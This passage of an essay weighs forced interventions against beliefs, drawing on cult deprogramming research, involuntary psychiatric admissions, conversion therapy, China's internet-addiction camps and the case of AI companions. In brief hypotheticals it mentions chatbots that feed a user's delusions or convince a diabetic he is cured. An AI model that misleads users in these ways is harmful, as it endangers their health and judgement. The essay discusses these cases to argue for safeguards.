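In the last row, deprogramming only made some people leave sooner. That row uses Beckford's figure, which is probably too high here because it describes new recruits. The former members in Langone's survey had belonged to their groups for 28 months on average, and most people who leave quickly have gone by then. Bromley's finding suggests a higher figure, because deprogramming seemed to work best on the people who were most likely to leave without it. No study followed similar members whose parents did not intervene, which would have been needed to settle the matter.

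Some of the successes may also have had nothing to do with force. Kent and Szimhart (2002), in *Exit Counseling and the Decline of Deprogramming*, quote Bromley's observation that deprogrammers who used no coercion often did just as well, and that their failures did less damage to the family. Szimhart used to be a deprogrammer, so he had an interest in presenting the work favorably, but Bromley was a critic of it. Kent and Szimhart also describe a psychologist who watched a five-day deprogramming of a Hare Krishna member and saw force only briefly, at the start.

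A failed deprogramming could make things worse. Groups had often warned their members to expect persecution, so an abduction seemed to prove them right, and one parent told Langone that the group had treated her son as a hero for resisting. Yet only seven of the 54 parents who answered the question thought deprogramming had done more harm than leaving their child in the group would have. Langone did not ask the children, so this result reflects only the parents' views.

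### How people fared afterwards

*The cult withdrawal syndrome* (Lewis and Bromley, 1987) surveyed 154 people who had left cults about seven symptoms, including nightmares, memory loss and violent outbursts. At least one symptom was reported by 27% of the 89 people who had left on their own, 76% of the 29 who had received voluntary exit counselling, and 89% of the 36 whom deprogrammers had held against their will.

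The middle figure casts doubt on the idea that deprogramming damages people, because those who had been free to leave their counselling were almost as likely to report symptoms as those who had not been free to leave. Families may seek help mainly for members who are already doing badly, and counsellors may teach people to notice symptoms and blame the group for them. Either would explain much of the difference without any harm from force.

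An earlier survey by Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman had found the opposite. Among more than 400 former members, those who had been deprogrammed said they took 14 months to recover, compared with 24 months for the others, and reported fewer than half as many lasting effects. But 71% of the people in this survey had been deprogrammed, far more than among former members in general. Langone, in *Research on Destructive Cults*, explains that samples found through organisations critical of these groups tend to include more deprogrammed people. Those who stayed in touch with such organisations were probably the ones deprogramming had suited, since people who had escaped and returned to the group were unlikely to join the mailing list.

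Former members differed in their attitudes as well as their symptoms. The researcher Trudy Solomon noted in 1981 that most of the horror stories about these groups came from people who had been through deprogramming. Stuart Wright interviewed 45 people who had left one of three groups on their own, and 67% said they were "wiser for the experience", while 9% felt duped or brainwashed. Wright recruited them through posters and newspaper advertisements, which may have attracted people who were at ease with their past.

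Leaving the Unification Church was often hard even for people who weren't forced to leave. Galanter (1983), in *Unification Church ("Moonie") dropouts*, found that about a third of 66 former members had suffered serious emotional problems after leaving, though they seemed settled by the time of the study, almost four years later on average. Most still felt some loyalty to the church. Those who had been deprogrammed were more hostile to the church and had gone on to coerce other members into leaving.

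### Does later gratitude justify force?

Parents who hired deprogrammers often expected their children to thank them eventually. This expectation can be turned into an argument that overriding someone's wishes is justified if that person will later approve, because then nobody is left with a complaint. The argument works well in simple cases, such as when friends take the car keys of a drunk woman who will probably be glad in the morning.

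She judges what her friends did by standards she held before she started drinking, which they did nothing to change. But a successful deprogramming changes the standards by which the person will judge it. A prisoner sincerely converted by thought reform might likewise have thanked his interrogators. The people in Galanter's study who went on to coerce others clearly approved of deprogramming, but they would have approved whether it had freed their minds or just replaced one set of opinions with another.

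Gratitude of this kind adds no evidence beyond the success rate. If 63 of 100 people leave a group and are glad, and the other 37 go back and are angry, the gratitude rate is 63% only because the success rate is 63%. The same problem makes it hard to learn anything from the three petitioners in the Katz case who dropped their appeals.

Later approval of an intervention counts for more if the person already wanted the change. Margaret Singer wrote that many of her patients had been hoping for a deprogramming because they wanted to leave and felt unable to. Most of those patients had been through one, so their memories of what they had wanted may have shifted, but if they were right, they were forced into a change they already wanted. Approval also counts for more if the intervention restored the person's ability to judge without telling them what to conclude, as sobering up does.

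Involuntary psychiatric treatment falls somewhere between deprogramming and sobering up. It is meant to relieve an illness rather than persuade the patient, but a patient may learn that agreeing with the doctors is the quickest way to be discharged. Researchers have asked thousands of patients afterwards what they thought of their treatment.

The largest of these studies, EUNOMIA, recruited 2,326 involuntary patients in 11 European countries. Interviewers asked them to rate their admission from 0 (wrong) to 10 (right). After one month 55% gave a score above the midpoint, and after three months 63% did. At three months, the share ranged from 46% at the Swedish site to 86% at the Italian one, and the patients' diagnoses and symptoms did not explain the differences. Such large differences between countries suggest that approval reflects more than recovery from illness.

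Approval also varied with treatment in hospital. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* analysed EUNOMIA data from ten of the countries and found that 57.7% of patients medicated by force later approved of their admission, compared with 64.6% of the others. Seclusion and physical restraint showed no clear link with approval. About one in nine of the patients interviewed were still in hospital and so had a reason to please the staff.

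Results in England were less favourable. Researchers interviewed 778 involuntary patients at 22 hospitals soon after admission and managed to interview 396 of them again a year later. Of those 396, 40% thought their admission had been justified. The views of the other 382 are unknown, so the share of all 778 who thought so could be anywhere from about 20%, if none of the 382 did, to about 69%, if all of them did.

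Some of the approval was there from the start. *Psychiatric patients’ attitudes towards being hospitalized*, a Norwegian study, found that nearly a third of involuntary patients said soon after admission that they wanted to be in hospital. These patients can't be counted as people who changed their minds because they were hospitalized by force.

Approval also doesn't show that the patient benefited. *Predictors of clinical and social outcomes following involuntary hospital admission* (Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues, 2011) found that patients made only limited health and social gains on average in the following year. Studies can't survey people who died because nobody admitted them, so the figures also don't reflect the strongest reason for using force, which is to prevent such deaths.

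Patients' reasons are more useful to someone deciding what to do. Katsakou and others asked some of the English patients to explain their views. Those who approved said that they had been too unwell to see that they needed help. Those who disapproved thought that something less coercive would have been enough. Patients with mixed feelings accepted that they had needed help, and many thought that hospital had prevented further harm but that less coercion would have been enough. An intervener who takes these views seriously will ask whether a milder measure would work before relying on the hope of being thanked.

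### Pausing a companion instead of deleting it

An intervention in an AI relationship is, in one respect, easier to undo than an intervention in a human one. The companion consists largely of stored text and a model that does nothing between messages, so a provider can stop it for a month and restart it exactly where it was. A human friend may have moved on after a month without contact.

Deletion gives up this advantage and destroys a record that a clinician may need. It may also provoke the danger it was meant to prevent. One of the men whose chats Moore and colleagues studied wanted to kill an AI company's staff because he believed they had killed his AI girlfriend. The rescuer, who believes that a mind is being held captive, might see a pause as continued captivity, but he would see deletion as murder.

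An intervener can preserve a companion in several ways. A read-only archive, like the one Doubao offered for three months, lets the user reread old conversations without receiving new replies. This would suit a bereaved user who wants the memories, but a deluded user could keep rereading the messages that misled him. An exported file of the persona and memories lets the user start again with another provider. It doesn't contain the original model, so the companion may sound different, as the GPT-4o user who missed Rui complained. The user could also get around a pause by loading the file into another chatbot the same evening. To prevent this, the provider or someone the user trusts could hold the copy until the pause ends.

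How an ending is presented also matters. Knox and colleagues list the lack of natural endpoints among the potentially harmful traits of AI companions, and give the example of Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s. Neglected ones died, which upset children, but some well-kept ones grew up, found a partner and left. Knox and colleagues suggest that a happier exit like this might spare users some distress. It could help the 15-year-old, who would know it was a story. The rescuer would believe that the captive had really escaped, so for him it would be a lie that fed his delusion.

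Providers know little about how people recover when a companion disappears for good. Studies of GPT-4o users and interviews with Doubao users record anger and grief, mostly in the first days or months, from people who chose to speak publicly. They don't show how long the grief lasts, how many people find another companion, or whether anyone is eventually better off. No study appears to have followed users for a year or more after they lost a companion and compared them with similar users who kept theirs. The former church members Galanter studied did settle in time, but most people who leave a church choose to, while Doubao's users had no choice. Until somebody does this research, neither providers nor critics have a basis for predicting whether users will get over the loss.

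### Choosing when the diagnosis may be wrong

The earlier formula for how sure an intervener must be, *p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*), gives a lower threshold when the intervention can be undone. Suppose that keeping the rescuer away from his chatbot for two weeks would prevent 10 units of harm if he is ill. Locking his account by mistake would do 10 units of harm, since he gets everything back at the end, while deleting it by mistake would do 60. Locking the account does less expected harm than inaction once he is more than 50% likely to be ill, but deleting it does so only above about 86%.

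The numbers are invented, but whatever they are, the brother should choose the lock over deletion. Even if he is 95% sure, so that deletion passes the test, a lock that lasts as long prevents at least as much harm and does less damage if he is wrong. Deletion could be better only if the stored copy were itself dangerous, for instance because the rescuer could easily break in and retrieve it.

This leads to a rule for choosing among measures:

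1. Discard any measure that probably wouldn't reduce the harm.
2. If waiting could cost a life or cause some other loss that nobody could make good, act now, with the mildest measure that would prevent it.
3. Otherwise, choose among the measures that would work about equally well the one whose mistakes can be most fully undone.
4. Fix a date on which the measure ends unless someone produces fresh evidence for continuing it.

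The second step allows force in an emergency, but, as the judge held in Eilers's case, only until the proper authorities can take over.

The fourth step is needed because a reversible measure stops being reversible if it goes on long enough. Toru Goto's relatives could have opened the door of his apartment on any day in those twelve years, but they could not have restored the time he had already lost. The end date also rightly puts the burden of proof on the intervener. If a lock lasts until the user proves that he is well, he may never manage it, but if it lapses after 14 days, the intervener has to justify renewing it.

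The rule has limits, because a measure can be easy to reverse and still be wrong. A brother who secretly rewrote the companion's persona could restore the old file in seconds, but if the rescuer found out, he might never trust his brother again. All four kinds of reversibility matter, though the technical kind is often the easiest to see and the least important.

Under the rule, the widower should be left alone, because nothing he is doing risks an irreparable loss. If that changes, his daughter could notice when she sees him on Sunday.

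The 15-year-old's case is harder. Her parents can return her phone, but a friendship may not survive a year of unanswered messages, so leaving her alone becomes riskier over time. They could limit the companion to weekends for a month, keep her conversations intact, and tell her the date when they will all discuss how it went. If she is sleeping better and has seen a friend, they will have some evidence that the limit helps. If she is simply miserable, they can restore weekday access, and should then look harder at why she stopped seeing her friends.

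The rescuer's brother should begin with the money, which is disappearing fastest. An order protecting the remaining savings would be easy to lift, and the rescuer would lose little if it proved a mistake. If a clinician then finds that the rescuer is probably ill and that the chatbot is making him worse, the next step would be a two-week lock. Whoever imposes it should tell him at the start when it ends, how to challenge it, and that nobody has deleted anything.

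## Abuse: how a power to correct beliefs is misused

Abuse here means using a power to correct beliefs for ends other than those of the person being corrected, or going further than the evidence supports. For example, anyone who can lock the rescuer's account for two weeks could also lock the account of someone who merely embarrasses his family. An honest mistake based on good evidence isn't abuse, but abuse doesn't require malice. Most people who hired deprogrammers were frightened parents who thought they were saving a child.

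### From gurus to girlfriends

Ted Patrick started by taking young people out of the Children of God. By 1980 he was also working on people who belonged to no religious group. Time's *Religion* mentions a woman whose mother opposed her coming marriage, and Susan Wirth, a 35-year-old college teacher in San Francisco whose mother wanted to wean her from far-left politics. Wirth campaigned against nuclear power and the death penalty. Four people pushed her into a van on the street. Her captors reportedly gagged her, threatened her and kept her handcuffed to a bed for two weeks, which cost her parents $27,000. She kept her politics and spoke out against deprogramming, but did not press charges against her parents.

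Stephanie Riethmiller was about 20 and sharing a flat with another woman in Ohio. According to *American Anti-Cultism and Deprogramming* (Shupe and Darnell, 2024), which gives only her initials, her parents feared that the roommate was influencing her to become a lesbian. Patrick declined the job because he was on probation, so the parents paid other deprogrammers $8,000. Riethmiller said they seized her on the street in 1981 and lectured her for a week about the evils of homosexuality, and that one of them raped her repeatedly. Shupe and Darnell treat the rapes as fact, but the criminal trial ended largely in acquittals and her civil claims failed, so the rapes remain allegations.

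In *Psychologically Kidnapped!*, Parker argues that opponents of brainwashing were mainly afraid of changes to the traditional family, and that this fear sometimes led them to use the same tactics outside religion. This fits Riethmiller's case well but explains less about parents who had watched the news from Jonestown. A simpler explanation is that the theory of mind control can be applied whenever a person has changed and someone else can be blamed for it, whether that is a guru or a roommate.

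The deprogrammers did not always adjust their methods to the new targets. Christianity Today's *And Now—Deprogramming of Christians Is Taking Place* (1983) describes two sisters, aged 21 and 18, who thought their mother was taking them shopping near Detroit. She took them to a guarded house, where deprogrammers separated them and showed them films about the Moonies and Jim Jones, though the sisters were Christians.

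With AI, the target is most likely to widen to include anyone who believes a chatbot is conscious. A clinic that had treated several people like the rescuer might start asking every new patient whether chatbots can have feelings, and record "yes" as a warning sign. It would then flag Ruth, who got her belief from a philosopher's book, and a student who campaigns for legal protection for AI systems. This is a possibility, not a documented practice, but the mistake would be easy to make because the rescuer does hold the belief and may be ill.

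### Who pays for the answer

The Cult Awareness Network told callers it was an information service and publicly disowned forced deprogramming. According to *Kickback Money from Deprogrammers to Anti-Cultists* (Shupe and Darnell, 2024), the network referred parents to deprogrammers, who passed back a percentage of their fees. Some of this money came as donations, which the deprogrammers made themselves or asked the families to make. Shupe, Darnell and the sociologist David Bromley elsewhere put these donations at up to a third of the network's revenue.

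A mother who called the network would have taken its advice as neutral, but the deprogrammer was paid only if she decided that her son needed deprogramming, and the network received a donation only if the deprogrammer was paid. The son's liberty was at stake, but he was not a customer of either. *If You Pay Us to Say It's a Cult, It's a Cult* (Shupe and Darnell, 2024) reports that when Jason Scott's mother called, neither the network nor the deprogrammer, Rick Ross, had heard of her sons' church. A helpline with nothing to gain could have admitted this and spent a week learning about the church.

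The figures need some caution. Shupe and Darnell were long-standing critics of the network and had worked with a lawyer for the Church of Scientology, one of the network's bitterest enemies. They first set out the charges in a conference paper, *CAN, We Hardly Knew Ye* (2000), which its publisher posted with a note that it did not necessarily endorse their opinions. The judgment in *Scott v. Ross* supports the claim that members routinely sent callers to deprogrammers, but not the claim about percentages. A deprogrammer's trial in 1993 revealed payments in the other direction, a monthly stipend from the network to him.

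The person paying for an intervention may also be serving his own interests. In 1990 an Amish husband in Indiana paid Patrick at least $10,000 to change the beliefs of his wife, Elma Miller. She had begun attending a breakaway group that discussed, among other things, whether the Bible gave any reason not to use motor-driven machinery. The Los Angeles Times' *Deprogrammer Admits Targeting Amish Woman* reported that Patrick admitted taking part, and that her captors took her from her parents' home and held her for 20 days. She escaped through a bathroom window. Patrick, who was known for getting people out of strict religious minorities, had this time been paid to return a woman to one. The couple later reconciled, and prosecutors dropped the case.

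A spouse could use an allegation of AI-associated delusion in much the same way. For example, a husband might want custody of the couple's two children. His wife talks to an AI companion at night and thinks it may have feelings. He picks forty screenshots from two years of conversations, pays a psychologist to read them, and gets a report that calls her delusional. If she has been leaving the children unfed while she chats, the judge needs to know, but the evidence would come from the school, the doctor and the children. Her opinion about machine feelings would add very little. No published custody ruling appears to have depended on such an allegation, though family lawyers will probably think of making one.

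### When no answer can clear the person

Shupe and Darnell also tell the story of J.B., who was brought up as a Catholic and became a Baptist and then a Pentecostal in the 1980s. His father thought somebody must be controlling him. Deprogrammers seized J.B. and lectured him about mind control. He told them they were using the very tactics they accused cults of using, and they replied that they were the "good guys". When he still refused to return to the Catholic Church, they decided he was not under mind control after all. They now said he had left because a priest had once molested him, which he also denied.

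His captors had changed the diagnosis but never considered that he might simply have become a Pentecostal. They treated his disagreement as a symptom, but it carried almost no information about whether he was ill. If 95% of ill people and 99% of well people deny being ill when relatives confront them, then a 50% chance that J.B. was ill falls only to 49% after he denies it. Disagreement is informative only when the ill and the well would disagree in different ways, for instance if one group can explain what would change their minds and the other can't.

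Conversion therapy, which tries to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity, applied the same reasoning to a whole class of people. American psychiatrists listed homosexuality as a mental disorder until the 1970s, so someone who said he was gay and healthy was by definition wrong about his own health. Practitioners gave patients electric shocks or drugs that made them vomit, though most conversion therapy now consists of talk.

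Justice Jackson describes one patient's experience in her dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Therapists told Mathew Shurka, who was a child when the therapy began, that his sexual orientation was a disorder caused by childhood trauma, an overbearing mother or an absent father. With so many possible causes, a therapist can find one in almost any family. Shurka's therapists blamed his mother and told him to avoid speaking to her, and he hardly spoke to her for three years. He became more isolated, more depressed and suicidal.

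Jackson also cites a review by the American Psychological Association, which found no empirical evidence that therapy in childhood can alter adult same-sex orientation. Former patients reported depression, guilt, suicidal thoughts and damaged family relationships, and many who had at first felt better described harm later. Most of this evidence is self-reported, and some patients were probably unhappy before they started, so we can't tell from it exactly how much harm the therapy did. But if the therapy doesn't work, it has no benefit that could justify even a modest risk.

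*Chiles* concerned a 2019 Colorado law that barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity but let them offer acceptance and support. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who uses only talk, said she helps clients reach their own goals, which for some include reducing unwanted attractions. In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for her 8 to 1. It held that the law, as applied to her conversations, favoured one viewpoint over another. The lower courts therefore had to apply strict scrutiny, under which a state must show that its restriction is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. The ruling did not protect shocks or other physical methods.

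Justice Gorsuch's best argument for the majority was that if states could ban whatever talk the profession currently considers substandard, a state in the 1950s could have banned counsellors from telling gay clients that nothing was wrong with them. Jackson replied that states have always regulated medical care, and that Chiles could still promote conversion therapy as long as she did not practise it on children. Both arguments have force. The majority was right that it is dangerous to let officials decide which beliefs a therapist may encourage clients to hold about themselves, but a 13-year-old whose parents booked the appointment cannot easily walk out.

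The Gazette's *Judge approves injunction for Colorado Springs counselor* (2026) reports that both sides agreed in June that Colorado would not enforce the law against Chiles's talk-only counselling while the case proceeds. An appeal judge, Harris Hartz, had argued that any scientific evidence of danger from speech alone would probably have emerged by then. But Jackson cites former patients who had only non-physical therapy, so the dispute is over how strong that evidence is.

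Colorado's legislators meanwhile turned to lawsuits. *Colorado governor signs bill allowing people to sue for damages* (Wilson, 2026) reports that former patients can now sue a mental health professional for malpractice without the usual two-year time limit. *Summary of Legislation 2026* (Jenson, 2026) adds that families can bring a wrongful death claim within five years. These suits require proof that the therapy injured somebody, a feature of malpractice law that the majority in *Chiles* had mentioned with approval. According to States Newsroom, legislators also passed a definition covering any practice that seeks to direct a patient towards a "predetermined" orientation or identity, which would include a counsellor pushing a child in either direction. Justice Kagan had written separately that a law neutral between viewpoints would raise a harder question, so Colorado's definition may fare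 better in court.

The word "predetermined" is useful for AI relationships too. A therapist who decides before meeting the widower that he must give up his AI partner, instead of asking what he wants from his evenings, has predetermined the outcome. After *Chiles*, an American state would probably struggle to ban what that therapist says, or to ban another therapist from encouraging the relationship, so the widower's main protection is that he can stop going.

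He would find it harder to escape a provider that reads his chats for signs of dependence. OpenAI has already done some reading of this kind, estimating emotional attachment from signs in its users' data. This would become abuse if a provider acted on those signs for its own benefit, or if users had no way to disprove them. A detector might classify "I love talking to you" as dependence and "I could stop whenever I liked" as denial. The provider could then lock out users who seemed likely to sue, or charge more to those who seemed least able to leave. Nobody has documented either practice. Detectors wrongly flag many healthy people, and a user whose protest counted against him would be in J.B.'s position, but without a deprogrammer to argue with.

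### A disease before the science

In 2008 Chinese psychiatrists led by Tao Ran, who ran a clinic at a military hospital in Beijing, proposed criteria for diagnosing internet addiction. These included spending about six hours a day online other than for work or study. No international diagnostic manual recognised the condition, and researchers disagreed about whether it was a disorder in its own right or a symptom of another condition, such as depression. While this was still disputed, hundreds of treatment centres and boot camps opened, and families paid them to take teenagers who had stopped going to school or quarrelled constantly about the computer.

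The best-known centre belonged to a public hospital in Linyi, in Shandong province, where the psychiatrist Yang Yongxin gave electric shocks to young people. By 2009 he had reportedly treated about 3,000 patients, most of them brought by their parents. Former patients said that staff used the shocks to punish them for breaking rules and for resisting treatment, so a teenager who said he wasn't addicted had a strong incentive to stop saying so. In July 2009 the Ministry of Health ordered an end to electric shocks for internet addiction because nobody had shown them to be safe or effective. The centre stayed open for years, using other methods, and in 2016 former patients were still complaining of electrical treatment.

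A few weeks after the ministry's order, staff at a camp in Guangxi beat 15-year-old Deng Senshan, who died less than a day after his parents left him there. That November the ministry issued draft guidance against confining or physically punishing young people to cure them of internet use. Camps continued to open, and in 2017 an 18-year-old, Li Ao, died within days of arriving at one in Anhui. National regulations in force since January 2024 forbid treating minors' internet addiction with abuse or coercion. The official responses were sensible, but they came after the injuries, and enforcement was weak for most of the period.

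Some of these teenagers did have serious problems, and in 2019 the World Health Organization adopted a diagnosis of gaming disorder. This doesn't vindicate the camps. The diagnosis requires loss of control and significant impairment, normally for at least a year, and sets no threshold for hours played. The existence of a disorder also doesn't show that shocks or beatings treat it. The label mainly shifted the burden of justification away from parents, who would otherwise have had to explain why they sent a son away for arguing about the computer, but could now say they were getting him medical help.

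If a residential programme advertised a cure for "AI addiction", the parents of the 15-year-old would have no good trials to check its claims against. They might also mistake her homesickness in the first week for withdrawal, which would seem to confirm the diagnosis.

Governments can use the same methods on a far larger scale. Since 1999, Chinese officials have tried to make followers of the spiritual movement Falun Gong renounce it, often in detention. In Xinjiang, from about 2017, the authorities held very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims in what they described as vocational training centres to counter extremism. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that these detentions may amount to crimes against humanity. A state like this decides which beliefs need correcting, pays for the correction and judges when it has succeeded, all roles that a safeguard would normally separate.

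A government could also end AI relationships for reasons unrelated to users' welfare. Some Chinese users suspected, without proof, that their government's 2026 rules were meant to raise the birth rate. A government with that aim would have a motive to call AI companions addictive, whatever the research showed. Shutting them down for that reason would be abuse under the definition used here, even if some users became happier.

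### Safeguards, and what they cost

Fear of abuse can also cause harm by discouraging people from intervening when they should. This harm is harder to see because, unlike wrongful restraint, it doesn't lead to lawsuits for false imprisonment. If a diabetic stops taking insulin because a chatbot has convinced him that he is cured, his sister cannot spend a month finding an independent assessor. Relatives who have read about deprogramming may also become so anxious about respecting someone's beliefs that they never ask whether he is eating. Safeguards should therefore apply to force but not to conversation. In an emergency, people should be able to intervene first, with safeguards following within days.

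The most important safeguard is a test that the person could pass while keeping the belief. Wirth could have shown that she held down a job and paid her rent, but her captors would have accepted only a change of politics. An assessor should write down before the interview which answers would count in the person's favour. The rescuer might pass by explaining how he will pay his bills, what evidence would make him reconsider, and why he hasn't yet seen any. He could then go home still believing in the captive mind. Some people who pass will later come to harm because of what they believe. That is a real drawback, but a test that requires recanting would also detain Ruth.

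Somebody independent should apply the test. The husband in the custody dispute should not choose the psychologist, and a clinic that sells treatment should not decide who needs it. If a provider wants to close an account because its owner seems deluded, the person who hears the appeal should not answer to the managers worried about lawsuits.

The person also needs a lawyer who argues for what the client wants rather than what the lawyer thinks would be good for him. A confined person may be pressured into signing away the right to a lawyer, as some of the church members in the Katz case may have been, so a judge should speak to the person alone before accepting the waiver.

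A time limit matters most where the science is unsettled, because a camp that charges by the month has no financial incentive to find that a teenager is well. The person's continued disagreement should not count as new evidence for extending the limit.

When a family pays a counsellor only if the treatment succeeds, the counsellor has an incentive to press the person until they say what the family wants to hear. Desperate families may find this arrangement attractive because they pay nothing if the treatment fails. Counsellors and assessors should charge the same fee whatever they conclude, and nobody should pay or accept money for a referral. A flat fee still leaves some incentive for bias, because an expert who always finds delusions will get more work from husbands who want that finding. Courts can reduce that problem by appointing the expert themselves.

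These rules depend on courts that can overrule the intervener, so they would have done little for a Falun Gong follower. They also cover only decisions about individuals. A government that wanted to end millions of AI relationships could order the providers to end them, and no user would get a hearing at which a lawyer could speak. Users would need a court willing to make the government state its purpose and produce its evidence, and journalists free to report the real purpose if it was different.
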